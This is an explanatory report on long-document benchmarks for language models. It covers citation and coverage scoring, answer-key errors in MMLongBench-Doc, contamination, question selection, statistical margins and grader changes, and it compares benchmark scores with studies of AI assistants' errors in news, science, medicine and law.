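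In one example with three expected insights, a summary fully covered the first but cited only one of its five source documents, along with a wrong one, for a citation F1 of 29. It partly covered the second, with an F1 of 73, and missed the third. Its coverage was (100 + 50 + 0) ÷ 3 = 50 and its citation score was (29 + 73) ÷ 2 = 51. The joint score multiplies the two for each insight before averaging:

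(100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 22.

A joint score of 22 therefore doesn't mean the summary included only 22% of the insights. The table shows results for three models, first with a whole collection and then with about 15,000 tokens of the most relevant documents.

| Input | Writer | Coverage | Citation | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Whole collection | GPT-4o | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 |
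| Whole collection | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Relevant documents | Claude 3 Opus | 81.4 | 50.7 | 42.5 |
| Relevant documents | GPT-4o | 76.6 | 54.6 | 43.4 |
| Relevant documents | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.6 | 64.1 | 44.6 |
| Relevant documents | People | 74.5 | 73.9 | 56.1 |

With the whole collection, Claude 3 Opus covered the most insights, but Gemini 1.5 Pro had twice its joint score because it cited sources much better. Given only the relevant documents, Claude and GPT-4o covered more insights than people did. The human scores come from just ten summaries, which two people wrote in two-hour sessions, and Laban and colleagues think more time would have raised them. Still, the models' main weakness in 2024 was evidently poor citation.

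The order of the documents also affected scores. Claude's joint score rose from 18.0 to 28.0 when the relevant documents came last, which resembles its bias towards the ends of novels. GPT-4o also did best with them last, while Gemini did best with them first. Chroma found no such effect in its needle tests, so position may matter more when a model has to choose among many facts than when it has to find one.

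These scores are a weak measure of faithfulness. A bullet point that matches no expected insight wastes space but incurs no other penalty, even if it is invented. A false detail added to an otherwise correct point may also go unpenalised.

Later studies have reused the documents but changed the test. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cut each collection to 20 documents. *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization* (2025) replaced the scoring with A3CU, which measures how much content a summary shares with a reference summary. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 29.2 on A3CU in *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025); its joint score in the original study was 37.8. Results from these changed tests can't be added to the 2024 table, and the trend for newer models on the original test is unknown.

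### Models and people in 2026

The best recent evidence comes from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Its five collections include Chinese novels, sets of news articles, science writing, recorded talks and EU laws. Three crowd workers ranked the summaries of each source without knowing who or what had written them.

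Evaluators ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so length doesn't explain their higher informativeness scores.

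These gaps are averages over all five collections and may not hold for novels, where faithfulness is hard to judge without having read the book. Contamination doesn't explain the human lead, because that lead grew when Liu and colleagues used newly written human summaries. They tested no older models, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed since 2024.

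## How errors in a benchmark distort comparisons between models

Most benchmark errors affect some models more than others, or one version of a test more than another, so they can hide a real improvement or make one appear where there is none. An error that lowers every model's score by the same amount does little harm to a comparison, because the gaps between models stay the same.

### Wrong answer keys

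Suppose 10% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, and no model matches any of them. A model's score is then its true accuracy multiplied by 0.9.

| True accuracy | Score | Failures per 100 questions | Failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 55 | 5 |
| 90% | 81% | 19 | 9 |
| 100% | 90% | 10 | 10 |

Wrong answers in the key lower the weaker model's score by 5 points and the stronger model's by 9, because the weaker model would have got more of those questions wrong anyway. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36. The errors are a bigger problem for anyone who studies failures to find out what models still can't do, because at a true accuracy of 90%, nearly half of the apparent failures are mistakes in the key (last column).

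This has already happened to SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no solution could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so the slowdown is weak evidence of whether the models were still improving.

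Zhang looked for similar faults in MMLongBench-Doc, the test of questions about PDFs, by checking answers that a document-answering system gave confidently but that scored zero. In a fair number of cases, the system was right or its answer was at least as defensible as the one in the answer key. The revised version, released in August 2026, changes 106 of the 1,082 entries (9.8%).

| Fault | Entries |
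|---|---|
| The key gives the wrong answer | 26 |
| The question contains a mistake, such as the wrong page or year | 19 |
| The question has two defensible readings | 19 |
| The key omits part of the answer or an equally correct form of it | 16 |
| The key says "Not answerable", but the document has the answer | 14 |
| The PDF supplied is not the one the question is about | 10 |
| The key gives an answer that the document doesn't support | 2 |

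Some of the mistakes are easy to make. One reference answer gave 17 as the number of entries in a troubleshooting table that has 15, because some of the text wraps onto a second line. Another gave the change in an Amazon allowance for returned goods as 60.3%, without showing that it was a decrease. One question appeared twice, once with the answer 46% and once with "Not answerable".

For 68 of the 106 entries, the fault was in the answer or the file, so a correct response would usually have been marked wrong. A perfect model would have scored about 94% on the old version, or 90% if it also failed all 38 questions with faulty wording. The true limit may be lower, because Zhang lists roughly 95 more questions, all about counting or listing, where a capable system's answer differs from the key but nobody has proved the key wrong.

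When a counting question asked about something the document didn't contain, the old key sometimes gave 0 and sometimes "Not answerable". For one brochure, it gave 0 as the number of dogs and cats on a page but marked a question about sunglasses "Not answerable". A model that always says "none" and a model that always declines therefore both lose marks, but on different questions. Zhang now accepts either response if the page or picture in the question exists and the thing is verifiably missing from it. If the page doesn't exist, only a refusal is accepted.

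Corrections can introduce errors too. Zhang reworded an ambiguous question about a company's total debt to ask for "all debt plus all lease liabilities", and then found that the new wording would also cover $41 million of short-term borrowing listed in a note.

Zhang reports that the same system scores higher on the revised version, but gives no before-and-after figures. The grader also changed. The old one extracted a short answer and compared its text with the key, so 1358000 didn't match 1,358,000. The new one uses a judge model to check whether the full response means the same as the reference. The higher score could come from the better key or the more sensible grader.

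An earlier, separate correction of the same benchmark allows a comparison. Veselka (2026), in *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model*, used a program to flag 342 suspicious entries, reviewed them by hand, modified 251 and removed 16. Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 52.6% on the original to 53.8% on the corrected version, Mistral Small 3.1 rose from 40.8% to 41.4%, and the largest Qwen3-VL model fell from 56.7% to 56.2%. These changes are much smaller than the five points in the example above. Many of the edits only fixed grammar or unclear wording. Models that score around 50% may also have failed most of the faulty questions anyway, so a model that scored 85% would be a better test of how much the errors matter.

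Zhang's method of finding errors is biased because it starts from questions that one system was marked wrong on. It finds wrong answer keys that lowered that system's score, but it can miss those that lowered other systems' scores. It also can't find wrong keys that gave the system credit for wrong answers. Zhang works for PageIndex, which sells document-search software and, according to VectifyAI's *PageIndex*, tests its product on questions from the revised benchmark. Zhang publishes each change, nearly always with the page or calculation behind it, so anyone can check them. But Zhang hasn't audited a random sample of the keys, and only that would show what share is wrong.

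Correcting labels can also change the gap between two models' scores. Atasoy and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges of whether summaries were faithful, scoring them first against the original human labels and then against the revised ones.

| Collection | Labels | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-C | Original | 86.0% | 87.7% | 1.7 points |
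| QAGS-C | Revised | 90.2% | 96.2% | 6.0 points |
| SummEval | Original | 88.7% | 86.9% | −1.8 points |
| SummEval | Revised | 91.0% | 90.7% | −0.3 points |

The revised scores are probably too high. When the two reviewers disagreed on a label, the researchers settled it by a vote that included the two models being tested. They also reviewed only 100 of the 242 disputed SummEval labels and assumed the rest would turn out the same way.

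### Contamination

Training on a test's questions and answers inflates weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores. Suppose two models have each memorised the answers to 20% of the questions. The one that would otherwise get 60% right now scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%, while the one that would otherwise get 90% right scores 92%. Training on the source documents without the questions is a milder problem, and its effect depends on how much of the documents the model remembers.

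The simplest check for contamination is to ask the questions without the documents. LongBench v2 reports that GPT-4o could answer a third of the benchmark's questions this way. A high score doesn't prove contamination, since guessing and general knowledge also contribute. Contamination is also possible when the score is low, because a model may decline to answer when it notices that the document is missing.

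Another check compares models' results on a public set of questions with their results on a private one. *OCRBench v2*, a test of reading text in images, has a private set of 1,500 images and cites the consistent trends across the two sets as a sign that the public results are reliable. These trends are good evidence that no single model has gained much from seeing the public set. They would not reveal a gain that all the models share, because the models' order would stay the same. Detecting a shared gain requires comparing the scores themselves, on two sets that are equally hard.

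Errors in the answer key offer a third way to check whether a model has seen a benchmark's answers. A model that gives the key's incorrect count of 17 entries in the troubleshooting table has either made the same mistake as the annotator or seen the annotator's answer. If it matches many such errors, especially odd ones, it is much more likely to have seen the answers. Zhang's list of corrections would make this test easy to run on MMLongBench-Doc.

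Many benchmarks are now wholly or partly private. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, it removed the 600 questions it had published with the first version. But Surge AI has released all 100 GDP.pdf tasks with their marking criteria, so any model trained since April 2026 could have learned from them, though there is no evidence that one has. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a similar test with spreadsheets, used requests and criteria that had not been public before its release. That protects the first round of results, but not the scores of models trained later.

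A private test set stops developers from training on the exact questions and answers, but a model may still have seen the documents if they come from the web. The questions aren't entirely secret either, because testers have to send them to the developer's servers to get responses. Outsiders also can't check a private answer key for mistakes, and most of the errors in AA-LCR and MMLongBench-Doc might still be there if their answers had been private.

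Developers can also prepare a model for a type of test without seeing the test itself. Veselka compared models trained only on documents of up to 104 pages with models that were trained further on documents of up to 336 pages. The first group scored 1.4 to 3.0 points higher on an average of five benchmarks, most of whose documents are fairly short. Veselka openly recommends this kind of preparation, which is legitimate. But the lower-scoring models might work better for someone with a 300-page contract.

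### Selecting questions that models fail

Surge AI kept a task for GDP.pdf only if at least two leading models had made a serious error on it. This makes the test harder for all models, especially those used for the screening.

Suppose three equally good models can each do 600 of 1,000 candidate tasks, and their failures are unrelated. The first two both fail 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the tasks, so a benchmark builder who keeps only the tasks that both models fail ends up with 160. On the finished test, the first two models score 0% and the third scores about 60%, although it is no better than the others. If the third model came out a few months later, it would look like a large advance.

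A task that is hard for one model is usually hard for others, so real failures overlap a lot and the actual effect must be much smaller. Surge AI also drew on a pool of models for the screening rather than using the same two each time, which spreads the disadvantage. But some of the effect must remain, so part of the rise in the best GDP.pdf score, from 25% to 35%, may come from newer models failing on different tasks rather than on fewer. Surge AI warns that the pass rates measure performance on tasks chosen to be difficult, not on professional document work in general.

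Some benchmarks use milder methods to make their questions hard. AA-LCR used only weaker models to check that its questions were hard. For *GDP.xlsx*, professionals started from a type of work that leading models had failed to do for them, but then wrote a new request. This probably still favours tasks that were difficult for the models of the time, though less directly than screening each question does.

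Removing easy questions has a different effect from keeping failed ones. For CritPt, a physics test in its index, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. If one of those models scores 30% on the remaining 40 problems, it would have scored (30 + 12) ÷ 70 = 60% on the full set, so its score halves with no change in its ability. Since all seven models lose the same 30 correct answers, their order stays the same and the gaps between them grow by a factor of 1.75. The only danger is comparing a score on the hard set with one on the full set.

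To find out how much a selection rule matters, a benchmark's builders could also publish results on a random sample of the candidate tasks, including those the models got right.

### Chance

A benchmark's questions are a small sample of all the questions someone might ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. AA-LCR has 100 questions. The best score was 69.3% at its release, according to Artificial Analysis, and 88.7% in November 2026. If these were results from two independent sets of 100 questions, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference would be

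1.96 × √(0.693 × 0.307 ÷ 100 + 0.887 × 0.113 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points. The rise of 19.4 points could then reflect a true difference of anywhere from about 8 to 30 points.

The rise is too large to be luck, but it isn't a good measure of progress because most of it came from the revision of the test. A margin of error covers only random variation from sampling the questions, and using more questions would not have corrected for a change in the test.

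On the original version, Kimi K3 scored 74.7%, just 5.4 points above o3. By the same formula the margin is about 12 points, which is more than twice the difference. But this is too pessimistic, since both models answered the same questions. If the set happened to be easy, it was easy for both. A question-by-question comparison takes advantage of this. Suppose the results for two models looked like this:

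| | Older model right | Older model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model right | 66 | 8 |
| Newer model wrong | 3 | 23 |

The newer model scores 74% and the older one 69%. They got the same result on 89 questions, which reveal nothing about which is better. All the evidence is in the other 11, which the newer model won by 8 to 3. The margin of error for the difference is now

1.96 × √(8 + 3 − 5² ÷ 100) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.064,

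or 6.4 points, about half of what it would be for separate samples. A lead of 8 to 3 could still be luck, but the comparison has become much sharper without a single extra question. The benefit depends on how often the models agree. If the newer model had won by 20 to 15, the margin would be almost 12 points. Anyone who wants to do this calculation needs each model's result on each question, and an average on a leaderboard isn't enough.

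Models also give different responses to the same question on different occasions. Repeating the test reduces the effect of this variation on the score. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on one science test and shows the uncertainty on its charts, and Surge AI runs each GDP.pdf task five times. But 500 attempts at 100 tasks provide less information than attempts at 500 different tasks. For a score of 35%, the margin of error would be about 4 points if the attempts were all independent, and about 9 if a model always got the same result on the same task. The actual margin must be somewhere between the two. Surge AI's leaderboard lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 35.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.6%, and without the results for each task, this gap is too small to show which model is better.

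### New versions, graders and settings

Benchmarks change for good reasons, such as to correct mistakes, adopt better judge models or replace ones that have been withdrawn. Artificial Analysis had to replace the grader for AA-Omniscience in early 2026 after the previous one, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, was withdrawn. Scores from before and after a change are not directly comparable, and adding a fixed number of points to the old scores does not fix this, because a change can affect some models more than others. After Artificial Analysis updated its graders and one of its tests in August 2026, most models' index scores barely moved, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

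The best way to make old and new scores comparable again is to run the older models on the new version. If only the answer keys or the grader have changed, the tester can regrade the older models' saved responses without running the models again. Artificial Analysis did this in November 2026, when it regraded every model on CritPt after its authors had improved the marking. It had earlier done the same for a coding test that had been failing correct programs for running too slowly. Regrading o3's original AA-LCR responses under version 1.1 would show directly how much better Kimi K3 is.

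Without such a result, two models tested on different versions can be compared through a third model tested on both. Kimi K3 scored 5.4 points more than o3 on the original AA-LCR, and Step 5 Preview scored 0.4 points less than Kimi K3 on version 1.1. Adding the two differences puts Step 5 Preview about 5 points ahead of o3. This assumes that the revision changed all scores by the same amount, which is doubtful because correcting an answer key helps strong models most. Testing several models, some weak and some strong, on both versions would show how the change in score varies.

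Reworded questions need new responses, since a model might have answered the new wording differently. But 976 entries in the revised MMLongBench-Doc are unchanged. Anyone with the old responses to these entries could grade those responses with the new judge and compare old and new systems on these entries alone.

Two testers can also get different results from the same questions at the same time. Surge AI and Artificial Analysis both run GDP.pdf, but they prepare the PDFs differently and use different judges.

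| Model | Surge AI | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.7% | 28.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% | 26.2% |

Both testers scored GPT-6 Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol, one by 3.5 points and the other by 5.0. But taking one model's score from each tester would give a lead of either 2.5 or 6.0 points, depending on which tester's score was used for which model.

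Small details of the set-up can affect a score as much as a new model does. Veselka found that putting a page number before each page image in the model's input raised a model's score on the corrected MMLongBench-Doc by 2.8 points when the training documents had page numbers too. This gain is plausible because the benchmark has questions that refer to pages by number. Instructions can have a much larger effect. In the experiment that varied the wording about refusals, one model's overall score on the same benchmark moved from about 48% to 60%.

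The effect of reasoning effort varies from test to test. On GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Neon 33.4% at high effort and 32.8% at medium, a difference of three attempts in 500. On Vectara's first collection, GPT-5 hallucinated more than three times as often at minimal effort as at high effort. A chart that compares an old model at low effort with a new one at maximum effort may therefore mostly show the effect of the setting. Epoch AI attributes some of the differences between its own scores and published ones to settings. The cause of a difference is hard to find because, according to Epoch AI, testers often don't report their prompts or temperature (how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words).

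### Which scores developers publish

For *MMLongBench-Doc* (2024), Yubo Ma and colleagues tested 14 vision models themselves. OpenIXCLab's current *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* provides official results for only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and asks other developers to submit their models by email. A developer whose model does badly has little reason to submit it, so the listed models probably do better on this test than the missing ones.

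Choosing which run to report can also inflate a score. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model that are all equally good, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 3 points above the true value. If the developer publishes only that score, the comparison with a rival tested once is unfair, even if every figure is reported accurately.

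Developers can also choose the questions. VectifyAI reports its product's accuracy on only 62 of the 1,071 questions in the revised MMLongBench-Doc. Each of the 62 asks for a fact stated in running text. The company explains that a wrong answer to such a question must come from faulty searching or reading, which is what it wants to measure. That purpose is reasonable, and the company says clearly which questions it used. But the version it tested can't read scanned pages, so a set without charts or pictures suits it well, and the result isn't comparable with a score on the full benchmark.

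Readers can guard against this by giving more weight to results from testers who run every major model on the same tests, with settings chosen beforehand. When only a developer's own figures exist, readers can check which benchmarks from its previous announcement are missing from the new one. A benchmark may be missing because it is saturated, as AA-LCR nearly is, or because the new model did worse on it.

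## How benchmark scores compare with studies of real use

Benchmarks test language models, but most people use a model as part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines a model with a search tool, instructions that the user never sees and a page that displays the answer with its links. Any of these can make the answer worse. Users may also ask vague questions or choose documents that are incomplete or out of date. Several research groups have therefore had journalists, clinicians and lawyers check AI output in conditions closer to everyday work. Most of the error rates they report are far higher than the hallucination rates on summarisation benchmarks, but the studies also count more kinds of error.

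### News

The broadest check on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, came from audiences. Journalists rated 2,709 responses and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

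A "significant issue" could be an unsupported statement, but the journalists also marked responses down for missing or irrelevant links, for presenting opinion as fact, for adding a slant and for leaving out context that a non-expert would need. Sourcing was the most common problem and accounts for most of the difference between the assistants.

| Assistant | Responses with any significant issue (%) | Responses with a significant sourcing issue (%) |
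|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |

The four assistants were nearly level on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of responses. Gemini's total was much worse because 42% of its responses had no link to a specific page, and many credited a broadcaster with information while linking to someone else's site or to nothing. The study's design may have encouraged this, because every question began with a request that few ordinary users would make, to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its material.

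The accuracy figure of 20% combines search failures with reading failures. When Copilot claimed that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, its source was a BBC article from 2006. It may have summarised that article accurately, in which case its answer would have passed a faithfulness benchmark. ChatGPT misread its source in an answer about Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction a British court had quashed. It wrote that the police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during the appeal.

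Quotations give the clearest evidence about reading because they can be checked word for word against the source. Of the 1,053 responses that contained direct quotes, 12% had a significant problem with them, and the rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. Perplexity, for example, changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" in a union leader's remark and kept the quotation marks. The meaning was the same, but a newspaper that printed the quote would have had to correct it.

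An earlier BBC study, which used responses from December 2024, also examined how assistants handled the BBC's own articles. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotes attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from them. Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025) reports that the share of responses with errors in their use of BBC sources ranged from 15% for ChatGPT to 34% for Gemini.

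ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both BBC rounds, and GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% on Vectara's first collection. Much of the gap between the BBC and Vectara results must come from the task. In Vectara's test the model rephrases one short article it is given, whereas the assistants had to find articles, decide which were current and combine them into an answer. The journalists also judged the answers by a broader standard than a detector does.

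The two BBC rounds offer some evidence of improvement. The share of responses with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If the responses were independent samples, the margin of error for that drop would be about 8 points, so it is probably real. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop is within the margin of error of about 7 points and could be chance. Much of it came from Gemini, which fell from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT, which still used the same model, didn't improve on accuracy. The comparison may understate progress, because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second.

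Public broadcasters have a stake in these results because they want more control over how AI companies use their articles, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Their journalists may have been stricter than other readers, particularly about credit and links. But many of the published examples are plain mistakes. In May 2025, three of the four assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same response.

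No repeat of the study from 2026 appears to have been published, so these figures describe products that ran on models from 2024 and early 2025.

### Scientific research

A summary of a scientific paper can mislead by claiming more than the paper does. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in 120 adults over 60. The summary "The drug lowers blood pressure" leaves out the age group, and a reader might apply the result to a 30-year-old.

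Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it turned a finding about particular participants into a general claim, put a past-tense result in the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the original texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

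The researchers also compared models' summaries with summaries by people and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for broad generalisations. If 20% of the human summaries contained one, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives about 1.2 to 1, or 55% of the models' summaries. The models' rate would then be much higher than the human rate but less than three times as high, although press reports tend to turn the odds ratio into "five times as likely".

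Newer models tended to overgeneralise more than earlier ones, even though scores for answering questions about long documents rose over the same period. This is good evidence that the two skills don't have to improve together. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

Summarisation benchmarks could easily miss these errors. Every word of "The drug lowers blood pressure" appears in the paper in some form, so a grader would fail the sentence only after noticing that it leaves out the paper's limit on the claim. The definition of an error is strict, however. Scientists often use the present tense for results they consider well established, so some of the changes counted as errors would not mislead a specialist.

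### Medicine

In *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked notes that a model had written from transcripts of consultations. Across 18 versions of the prompts and workflow, 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes contained a hallucination. The clinicians marked 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts as wrongly left out of the notes.

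A hallucination rate per sentence looks much lower than a rate per document. At the per-sentence rate reported here, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination, by the same calculation as for longer summaries on Vectara's leaderboard. The share would be lower if the errors cluster in a few notes.

The clinicians classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Omissions were more common, but only 17% were major. By changing the prompts and workflow, the researchers brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells such software, so it would be valuable for an outside group to repeat the study.

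Evidence from real patients is harder to get. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that nearly half of clinical AI studies still rely on simulated scenarios.

The medical benchmark MLCR-AA is also simulated, but its questions are based on the work of insurance staff who have to reconstruct what happened to a claimant. Wisedocs, which makes software for reviewing medical records, built it with ten invented cases, each containing 50 to 150 summaries of medical visits. Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes six levels of question. An easy question asks for the date of an injury, while an expert one asks why the claimant hasn't been able to return to work, which no single visit record explains. Another type combines a question that the record answers with one that it doesn't, so a model has to answer the first part and decline the second.

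Artificial Analysis runs the test on 60 private questions from the hardest levels, three times each. The three judge models pass a response only if it is complete and nothing in it contradicts the record. The table shows the best results from Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* in late November 2026.

| Measure | Best model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.9 |
| Complete | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.8 |
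| Accurate and complete (pass rate) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 43.9 |

The judges found that GPT-6.2 Sol contradicted the record in only 2 of 180 responses. The main difficulty is giving complete answers. For example, one question asks in part whether the record contains a formal refusal of surgery, and a complete answer has to say that it doesn't. An accurate account of the patient's doubts about surgery could still fail by leaving this out.

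Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1*, from August 2026, shows that a model can score high on accuracy but low on completeness. GPT-5.6 Terra was accurate in 93.7% of its judged responses but complete in only 33.9%. Claude Opus 5 was slightly less accurate, at 88.6%, but scored 86.1% on completeness. Someone who checked only for false statements would choose Terra over Opus 5 and get answers that usually left out something important.

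Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate in August, at 64.4%, about 20 points above Claude Fable 5.2's score in November. This is poor evidence that the newer model is worse, because both the judges and the definition of a complete answer had changed.

These questions are also hard to mark. Wisedocs rewrote the marking instructions because its judges kept disagreeing. In its calibration sample, this raised the agreement between a Claude judge and a GPT judge on accuracy from 12.9% to 62.3%. (The first figure is well below the 50% expected from coin tosses, so the sample probably consisted mostly of disputed cases.) The GPT judge penalised small omissions, while the Claude judge tended to pass a response whose overall story was right even if some details were wrong.

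The top pass rate on MLCR-AA is less than half the top AA-LCR score of 88.7%, although the same company runs both tests and the medical records are shorter. Most AA-LCR questions have a short answer, such as a company name or a percentage, which a model can get right without explaining how it got there. Reports for insurers and doctors usually have to include the explanation.

### Law

Companies that sell legal research tools presented retrieval as a solution to hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that claim on products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024, using just over 200 legal questions. They counted a response as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

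Retrieval therefore helped, but even the best product, Lexis+ AI, answered only 65% of the questions accurately. Some questions deliberately contained a false premise, which may have raised the error rates above what lawyers would see in ordinary research. The products have since changed, so the study is better evidence of how much retrieval helped in 2024 than of how well current tools perform.

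Newer evidence comes from the Legal Agent Benchmark by Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. In this benchmark, a model works as an agent, opening files, searching them and writing documents over many steps. It gets a closed set of client documents, some of them irrelevant, and is expected to produce work that a partner at the firm could review. One public task is to go through the contracts of a company up for sale and report which ones let the other party object to a change of ownership.

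Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly influenced which outputs lawyers preferred. The *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which Artificial Analysis developed with Harvey, therefore checks each piece of work against the source documents. It distinguishes material hallucinations, which would mislead a reader on a point of substance, from minor ones, which are errors but are unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. One material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of three judge models that find every marking criterion met.

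The test has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. These are selected results from early December 2026, with each model at its maximum effort setting.

| Model | Score (%) | Criteria met (%) | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8 | 94.4 | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0 | 93.8 | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1 | 95.5 | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9 | 96.0 | 1.68 |
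| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6 | 90.6 | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2 | 91.0 | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, met more of the criteria than any other model among the top 15 entries, but its work contained about 200 material hallucinations over the 120 tasks. If these were spread randomly across the tasks, only about 19% of the tasks would have none (e^−1.68 ≈ 0.19), and the model's score could not exceed that. A benchmark that measured only whether criteria were met would make this model look like one of the best choices for a lawyer.

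OpenAI's models have a different weakness, which is omission. Astra for Law 6.2 produced 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about four in the whole test. Removing them could raise its score by three or four points at most, so nearly all of its failures come from missed criteria. On MLCR-AA too, the models that make the fewest false statements still leave things out.

As on GDP.pdf, missing one criterion loses credit, so work that scores low can still be useful. A lawyer who notices what is missing may only need to add a paragraph.

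GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.4 points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. This gain is promising, but it amounts to about eight tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each task only once. Results from before version 1.1 can't be used to extend the trend, because the tasks, the judges and the treatment of hallucinations have all changed. Claude Fable 5 led that earlier version with 14.2%, according to Artificial Analysis. The testing company Vals AI also runs Harvey's private tasks, but it uses a different set-up and warns that its results aren't comparable with those from Artificial Analysis.

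### Why the results differ

Benchmark builders usually remove questions that have more than one defensible answer, but people often ask them. In the news study, 48% of responses to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had significant issues, not counting sourcing problems. The figure was 9% for a question about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A news assistant's average error rate therefore depends heavily on what its users ask.

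Real documents also contradict each other. The death toll of the Myanmar earthquake rose as rescuers found more bodies, so two accurate articles from different days gave different numbers. Again excluding sourcing issues, the EBU found significant issues in 47% of responses to the question about the death toll. A model can be faithful to the older article and still give a wrong answer. Most faithfulness benchmarks avoid this problem because they supply one document and treat it as correct.

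Assistants sometimes answer even when the document they need is missing. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of 3,113 questions in the full study, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. Unanswerable questions test whether a model declines when it lacks the evidence, but many leaderboards don't include any.

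Poor scans are another difference. Medical and legal files often arrive as faxes or photocopies, sometimes with handwriting in the margins, while MLCR-AA gives models clean text summaries of the visits. Wisedocs lists more realistic documents as future work. In its original tests, Wisedocs mixed unrelated forms, such as vehicle inspection reports, into the records and found only a small effect on accuracy. A page about another patient with the same surname would be a harder test, because a vehicle inspection report is easier to ignore.

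Product settings can matter as much as the choice of model. On Harvey's benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.1% at medium effort and 15.0% at maximum effort, while the cost per task rose from $2.49 to $6.35. A company that builds a product on this model may choose the cheaper setting, and its customers probably won't know. The published score they see is likely to be for maximum effort.

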